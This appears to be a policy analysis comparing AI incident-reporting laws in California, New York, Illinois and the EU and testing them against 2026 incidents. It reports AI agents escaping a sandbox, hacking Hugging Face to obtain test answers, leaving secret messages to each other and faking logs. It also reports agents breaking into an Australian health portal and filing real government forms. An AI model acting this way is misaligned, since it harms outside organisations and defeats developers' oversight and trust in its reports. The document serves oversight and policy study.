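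New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in almost exactly California's words, with the same four kinds of incident, the same conditions for deception, and the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look like an intentionally coordinated set. Developers therefore have only one definition to learn, but the other two laws will usually leave out any incident that California's does.

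The deadlines are shorter. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. This test is objective, so a developer can't extend the deadline by putting off its decision. It resembles Australia's rule, under which Clinical Labs had to act once it had reasonable grounds to believe that a serious breach had happened.

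The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, is less clear. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The rule is as strict as Illinois's if the earlier date counts, but if the developer can choose, it controls its own deadline, much as a listed company does when it decides whether a cyber incident is material. The stricter reading makes more sense, because the second date would have no effect if a developer could always wait for its own determination.

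New York developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, while Illinois developers report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Both states have California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger and exempt incident reports from public records requests. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and again applies only to large developers.

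The states also differ in how their requirements can be updated, which could matter more than the penalties. New York's office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements that developers provide information after an incident, so it may be able to fill some gaps without a new statute. Cal OES has no general power of this kind. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

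Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer follows its safety framework, which must cover how it identifies incidents. Illinois can therefore learn of a weak reporting process before an incident exposes it, though the auditor does not have to review each decision not to report.

### How the wording narrowed

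California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, had a lower threshold. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about four kinds of event, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The events were:

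- a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested;
- theft, leak or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had a similar list. It would have required developers to report known cases of critical harm, and also any listed event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm. Under either bill, if a foreign intelligence service had stolen a developer's model weights, the developer would probably have had to report the theft within three days, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

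These bills would still have left the developer to decide whether a strange action by a model demonstrated a higher risk of mass casualties. SB 53 requires much the same judgment about deception, but the bills would have required it for thefts, escapes and failed controls as well.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the changes they had made to answer opponents. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm", removed independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

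New York then followed California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's text. She and the bill's sponsor agreed on a version that used much of California's text and kept some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and they repealed the first version before it took effect. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's bill also lost its audit requirement during the negotiations.

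A state needs reports most when only the developer knows about an event, and often these events haven't hurt anyone yet. Regulators learn about most deaths and billion-dollar losses anyway. Still, there is a reasonable case for requiring actual harm. A death or an injury is much easier to establish than an increase in risk, so the developer has less room for self-serving judgments. The requirement also spares a small state office from reports about every odd thing a model does.

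The harm requirement also fits poorly with California's stated reason for requiring reports. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that incident reports help the government respond if models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". A report that arrives after 50 people have died comes too late to help the government prevent those deaths.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for making developers publish their safety frameworks, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the incident definition, because a state that relies on transparency instead of detailed rules has a greater need to know when a developer's safeguards fail.

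### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for AI systems and for the models inside them. A hospital's diagnostic program is a system, while the general-purpose model it runs on is a model. Both duties concern a "serious incident", which the Institute for Law & AI quotes as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
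- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition also requires harm, but far less than California's "catastrophic harm". One death can be enough, even if no one lost control of the model.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The company that supplies the system must report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company can meet these deadlines with an incomplete report and complete it later.

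Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act does not set a deadline in days.

Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The Institute for Law & AI thinks "property" in this definition probably means physical objects, which would make the definition a poor fit for cyberattacks. On that reading, neither the $900 million attack on the payment company nor a theft of model weights would count as serious harm to property, although the attack might still qualify as a serious incident if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

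The Commission has tried to fix this in guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment, including by the model itself. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, takes the same approach and adds deadlines that run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

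| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Similarly, Item 8.01 in American securities law lets a company disclose a cyber incident without conceding that it is material.

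A developer that has signed the Code would therefore have five days to report a serious theft of weights, even if nobody was hurt. California law would not require it to report the same theft. But neither the Code nor the guidelines explain exactly what makes a breach serious. They also do not bind developers or courts, so a developer could argue that the Act's own definition prevails. The Institute for Law & AI finds the Commission's reading compelling, because the Act would otherwise miss many of the incidents that matter most for models. The institute also says it is unclear whether the duty covers near misses, or models that a developer uses only internally and has not put on the EU market.

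### What is enforceable in December 2026?

California can enforce its reporting duty now, and New York and Illinois can enforce theirs from 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives its start date.

Article 55 has applied in the EU since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would have to show that the developer broke the Act itself, so missing the Code's five-day deadline would not be enough unless the delay was also "undue". Article 73 applies to little so far, because EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

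California's definition could change. In September 2026 the Governor of California issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in response to a series of AI incidents that year. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the order directs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers loss of control more widely. In November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Neither action amends SB 53, because only legislators can rewrite a definition in the statute.

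Congress could also replace all three states' rules on incident reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, that would override them. In mid-November, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) still treated federal AI legislation as a task for the incoming Congress and noted that the president might veto any bill.

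| | California | New York | Illinois | EU: most capable models | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Supplier of the system |
| How bad | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California | One death, or other serious harm on the Act's list; the Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | One death, or other serious harm on the Act's list |
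| How likely | Harm has happened, or deception shows a materially higher risk | Same as California | Same as California | Harm or a serious breach has happened | Harm has happened, and the system probably contributed |
| When the clock starts | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved (Code) | Awareness of the incident |
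| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 to 15 days |
| Who is told | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office | National authorities |

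## Did the AI thresholds catch the incidents of 2026?

The thresholds mostly did not catch the incidents, at least in the United States. In 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that by the end of November none of these incidents had clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. The incidents tested only California's law, because it was the only one of the three in force. An attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July and a break-in at an Australian government health portal in June best show what California's threshold leaves out.

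### Four days in July

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. They looked there for the answers to the test.

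The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators. Hugging Face detected the intrusion after several days and on its own stopped it, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 21 July, 12 days after the attack began, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

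### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under California's SB 53. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides this category into three conditions, all of which must hold before a developer has to report.

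The first condition is that the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But they might have just used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had hidden their actions.

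In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an outside investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log entry is a deceptive technique by almost any definition, but it counts under SB 53 only if it helped the agents get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The first condition therefore looks much easier to meet than it did in July.

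### Does SB 53 exclude safety tests?

The second condition is that the deception took place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Journalists have described this exclusion as broader than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local describes the reporting duty as covering only incidents outside an evaluation.

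The statute, as the California Legislature published it, doesn't support either description. The exclusion appears only in the deception category. If a model escaped its developer's control during a test and killed someone, the developer would have to report the death. Even for deception, the exclusion covers only evaluations that a developer designed to provoke "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get round its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion, because they had seen nothing to suggest that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company.

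OpenAI could reply that a model in a hacking test is invited to bypass every kind of control, including the sandbox's. That reading goes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. It would also mean that developers hardly ever had to report deception during security tests, in which they often run their models with fewer safeguards.

### Did the attack show a higher risk of catastrophe?

The third condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet. Most improvements in AI make its actions more consequential, so greater hacking ability by itself is weak evidence of that. An attack that caused limited financial harm also falls far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property.

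A reasonable counterargument is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The law also counts damage to intangible property, so a similar attack on a bank could in principle cause $1 billion of damage without breaking anything physical.

The answer depends on what "increased" means. If it means that the risk is higher than people had reason to think, the attack arguably qualifies, because nobody had publicly documented AI agents carrying out such an attack by themselves before. If it means that the agents' behaviour made a catastrophe more likely, the case is weaker, since OpenAI stopped the tests and secured the unreleased model. SB 53 doesn't settle which meaning applies. By the end of August, OpenAI could have defended either reporting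 the attack or not reporting it.

### The August hearing

Two California Assembly committees questioned state officials and AI companies on 10 August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's emergency office, Cal OES, had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". This account relies on an automatic transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

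Snow did not explain which condition the attack had failed to meet. He referred to Bauer-Kahan's earlier description of the law as requiring a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. That description left out deception, as did the background paper for the hearing, which listed only incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion of damage. Cal OES may have considered the deception category privately, but nothing in Snow's answer suggests it did. METR's finding about the faked logs did not come until about two weeks later.

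OpenAI was less definite than the state. Its representative, John Lindsay, told the hearing that he could not yet "give a categorical legal or policy classification" because the company had not finished its investigation. By then 20 days had passed since OpenAI's announcement. A developer has 15 days to report after discovering a critical safety incident, so a developer still deciding whether an event qualifies can argue that the 15 days have not begun. The uncertainty about the deadline made little practical difference in July because OpenAI had already told the public, but it would matter a great deal if a developer had kept quiet.

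A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the outcome to Mission Local, saying that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover every cyber incident that involves an AI company. That principle is sensible, since an emergency office doesn't need a report about every stolen laptop at an AI company. But it is a weak defence here, because OpenAI's own models carried out the attack, and legislators named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that concerned them in the opening findings of SB 53.

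State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it. The attack probably did fit that bill's list of events, which included a model acting in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of controls. The bill did not require proof of deception, but the event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could still have argued that the attack was too far from a catastrophe to qualify.

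Wiener seems to have become more critical over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### A report to Brussels

Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because it arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and the Commission's broader guidelines are not binding.

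The guidelines may have mattered anyway. A developer that sees cyberattacks among the regulator's examples knows it is expected to report them, while under SB 53 it has to work out what "materially increased" means. The penalties could also explain the difference, since the EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. One case can't show which mattered more, or whether OpenAI would have reported without either.

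### Eighty-three days to a public inbox

In the second incident, in June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an online portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

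The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
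| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |

It was 18 June in the United States when the break-in happened, so counting from that date gives 84 days before the email instead of 83. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of records of its agents' activity. It then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency.

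OpenAI has explained only the second delay. It waited until it had completed its internal investigation, and has since acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Fischer and Presta. European data protection law avoids this problem by accepting incomplete first reports. A reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened the 29 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before them.

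OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", although it described the company's later cooperation as constructive. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious cyberattacks, and that they were not suited to identifying or handling a novel incident of this kind. A reporting duty would therefore have been less effective than it should be unless reports also went to an office that knew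 how to handle them.

The review's third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's or user's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government has gone further than this fairly cautious recommendation. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans to put mandatory protections into an AI bill next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly.

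### Why a personal data law would probably not have applied

Australia already had a reporting law, under which the Federal Court penalised Clinical Labs. But it covers only breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm to someone the information concerns. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Albanese also said that the agent had obtained nothing involving people's personal details. If that is right, the law does not cover the incident, and there is no need to assess whether serious harm was likely.

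OpenAI would probably not have had to report even a leak of patient records. Breach notification laws place the duty on the organisation that holds the data, which was Services Australia. That usually makes sense, because criminals don't report their own break-ins. But when a company's AI agent breaks in by accident, the company may be the only one that knows. Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email, so for 83 days it could not have reported anything.

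SB 53 does place the duty on the developer, but its threshold would have excluded this incident too. The break-in injured nobody, and the published accounts don't suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. If the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell Cal OES by about 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency.

### What the companies found in their own records

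OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 logs from similar tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. A contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, while Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access. The real organisations had names very similar to those of the test's invented targets.

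These cases differ from the attack on Hugging Face because Claude did not escape from a sandbox. Guru's account also doesn't suggest that Claude deceived Anthropic, so the fourth category of SB 53 would not apply. One of the models was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less capable models.

Other incidents emerged over the following months. The table combines accounts from KQED, Mission Local, Fischer and Presta, and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

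| Developer | What its models did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Left a sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Meta | Gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's live systems | Meta disclosed it over the summer |
| OpenAI | Took over a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September |
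| Anthropic | Filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site | Anthropic told the government and disclosed it in October |
| Google | Broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Google disclosed it after nearly two months, when The Wall Street Journal asked |

The visa applications had an ordinary cause. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications.

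### Uncovered or unreported?

On the public facts, nearly all of these incidents fall outside SB 53, because they injured nobody and did not clearly involve a model deceiving its developer. The companies broke no Californian reporting duty by delaying or withholding reports of those incidents, so not all of this was underreporting. The incidents are evidence that the threshold is narrow, but they offer very little evidence about whether developers obey it.

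The attack on Hugging Face is the one arguable exception. If the faked logs helped the agents evade OpenAI's monitoring and the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk, OpenAI had a duty to report it to Cal OES. But Cal OES's view is that the attack fell below the threshold, so it would presumably be hard to penalise OpenAI for reaching the same conclusion.

Outsiders also can't check whether developers have reported other incidents. The reports are confidential, and Snow did not directly answer when Bauer-Kahan asked whether any had arrived. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Cal OES's first annual summary, due in 2027, could show whether developers have reported anything, though it will not name them.

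### What voluntary disclosure supplied

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure in the Hugging Face case gave the public far more information than SB 53 would have required. A report to Cal OES can be very short, and the public would not have seen it. OpenAI instead published a technical report and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. The disclosures also helped other companies, since Anthropic might not have searched its logs without OpenAI's announcement.

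But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore learned a lot about the agents but much less about OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it was an "open question" what OpenAI knew and when.

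The earlier activity might have served as a warning. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before its agents broke into another company but had not managed to fix the problem in time. A regulator that heard about the first signs in May might have asked what OpenAI was doing about them. No state law clearly required OpenAI to report those signs, and the outside investigators could not examine them.

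Voluntary disclosure also depends on each company's willingness to look for incidents and admit to them. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping their limits, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had no incidents. By the end of November, both Google and Meta also had incidents on the public record. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, which gives every company a reason to disclose less.

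The White House has asked for more than voluntary disclosure but has not yet created a clear legal duty to report. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the federal government. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that still no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents.

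### The official investigations

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, according to a September article in Mission Local. The article does not specify which laws the investigation concerns. Members of Congress have also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. In Australia, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident, Bot Mutiny reports.

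Bonta's investigation could matter even if he accepts that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which must cover the risk that a model used internally evades their oversight. It forbids them to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Bonta could therefore examine what OpenAI did after it noticed the irregular activity in May, which the outside investigators had agreed not to cover.

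## Which events should trigger an AI incident report?

A reporting duty would have covered most 2026 incidents if it had listed events that developers can see in their own records, such as a model entering someone else's computer system. California's SB 53 instead makes most reports depend on injury or enormous damage, and the rest on a judgment about catastrophic risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the type of incident and how far the risk has materialised as separate design choices. Legislators can therefore require developers to report an event whether or not it has hurt anyone.

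### Four triggers for one break-in

Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment overnight and opens files on another company's server. An engineer finds the connection in the logs the next morning. The table shows what the developer must find out before deciding whether to report, and how it could rationalize not reporting.

| Trigger | What the developer must find out | A reason not to report |
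|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | What the other company lost, and whether the agent caused it | The loss was small, or the other company's poor security was to blame |
| Judged risk | Whether the break-in shows that a disaster has become more likely | The agent was only looking for test answers |
| Listed event | Whether the agent entered the system without permission | The server was open to anyone, so nobody broke in |
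| Surprise | What its staff had expected the agent to do | They had always thought this might happen |

Developers are badly placed to measure harm because most of the evidence is on someone else's servers. But with a harm trigger, regulators don't have to predict every cause of an incident, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out. If a model hurts people in a way that nobody imagined, the event still counts. Many definitions are based on harm. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption of critical infrastructure.

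A judged-risk trigger can bring in reports earlier, but Arnold and Llerena point out that it is circular. A developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception, or shows a higher risk to the public, until someone has investigated. The law shouldn't require the developer to already have the information that the report is supposed to produce. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", which is hard to reconcile with asking each company to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Risk judgments are more useful after reports arrive, when officials decide which ones to investigate.

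With a list of reportable events, the developer mainly has to establish facts. The developer can still argue about words such as "access" and "permission", and some events won't match any item. When one of Anthropic's models filed visa applications on a live government website, it used a form that anyone can open, so it arguably entered nothing without permission. A list, like the other three triggers, is useless if the developer keeps no logs.

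Surprise is the trigger that best fits the purpose of reporting, because a regulator learns most from events that contradict what people believed. It is also the easiest trigger to evade. Staff at a developer have usually discussed almost every kind of misbehaviour, so the company can nearly always say it expected what happened. A pessimistic developer would also have less to report than a complacent one. Written predictions made before each test would help, but companies could make them vague.

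The industry currently treats sharing this kind of information as voluntary. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from informal information sharing, in which a developer might tell officials about a new capability or early results from its own testing. Voluntary sharing suits findings that are too uncertain to define in a statute, but it also allows developers to withhold embarrassing findings.

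### How wide should the trigger be?

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report at Governor Newsom's request, three months before he signed SB 53. They recommended starting with "a tightly defined set of harms" and widening it with experience, because reporting systems in other fields had sometimes used criteria so broad that important reports got lost among trivial ones.

SB 53 is narrow because it is limited to severe incidents, but not all of its criteria are tightly defined. A death is severe and easy to identify. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is severe but very hard to identify, while the copying of a model's weights is easy to identify whether or not anyone gets hurt. A law could follow the recommendation for tight definitions without setting the bar at 50 deaths or $1 billion. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted legislators to consider letting the responsible agency widen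 the criteria.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena argued for a much wider trigger. They would require reports about whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk:

- unexpected events;
- signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking;
- failures of safety or security.

Theft of a model or loss of control would require a report even if it did no harm. Deception would also be enough to require one, but so could incidents that involve neither deception nor loss of control. Arnold and Llerena think a trigger this wide is reasonable because state laws require such short reports, and they would keep the narrower categories for more demanding disclosures.

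Arnold and Llerena diagnose SB 53's problem well, but their proposal isn't yet a workable trigger. The developer would be the first to judge whether an event would change the public's understanding. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to fill in the details through rulemaking, but until it did, a developer could give much the same excuses as under SB 53.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Requiring reports of incidents at these stages would have made a great difference in 2026. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggested a mandatory system for AI that developers had already deployed, which would probably have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because that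 attack came from an internal test that included an unreleased model.

Near-miss reporting would be new for most governments. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using information available at the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

Some lawmakers have begun to move away from requiring harm. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the proposed federal FRONTIER Act has four independent triggers, three of which require no harm. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a state plan that would "expand safety incident reporting", but it doesn't specify which events would be added. The summary of the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published eight days earlier, is similarly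 general, asking California to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. The report also treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to Cal OES, which receives the incident reports.

### What OpenAI asked for

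On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI's definition, as quoted by Constantin, covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

This wording is much clearer than SB 53's deception test, and "could" means that the developer need not wait for a successful theft. The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare break-in, where the agent retrieved non-public data. But it covers only one kind of danger. It would exclude a model that switched off its developer's monitoring, because the model would not have bypassed a third party's controls. It would also exclude a foreign agency's theft of a model, since the definition concerns what models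 do. An agent that damaged a hospital's computers without accessing confidential information might not qualify either, because an incident must meet both parts of the definition.

OpenAI had opposed the law a year earlier, and its change of position made some people suspicious. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the requirements could become a regulatory "moat". Established developers can afford safety staff and monitoring technology, while new competitors may struggle to. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". It now says its own stronger safeguards have required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

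Kimura's concern applies more to monitoring than to reporting. Watching every model throughout its development costs far more than sending a state office a one-page report when a model breaks into another company's systems. California could adopt a wider reporting trigger and decide separately how much monitoring to require of smaller developers. SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, so it already excludes most start-ups. Kimura himself thought the changes might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

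OpenAI may also have had a simpler reason to favour this definition. It describes the kind of incident that OpenAI had already disclosed, so it would add little to what the public knew about the company. Whatever OpenAI's motives were, this limitation is a reason to treat the definition as one item on a longer list.

### Car crashes and the question of fault

Road safety offers a precedent for a trigger that doesn't require a company to judge its own technology. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company did not have to decide whether the system had caused the crash, a question it had an incentive to answer in its own favour.

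The order also sorted crashes by visible facts. A company had one day to report if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a tow truck removed a vehicle, or the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies reported less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles once a month. Airbag inflation is a poor measure of how dangerous the software is, but it is hard to dispute whether it happened.

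The order did not overwhelm NHTSA. Its first summaries, published in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers, partly because some receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. Even with a clear trigger, companies that can detect more crashes will report more of them. The same will happen with AI incidents if some developers search their logs and others don't.

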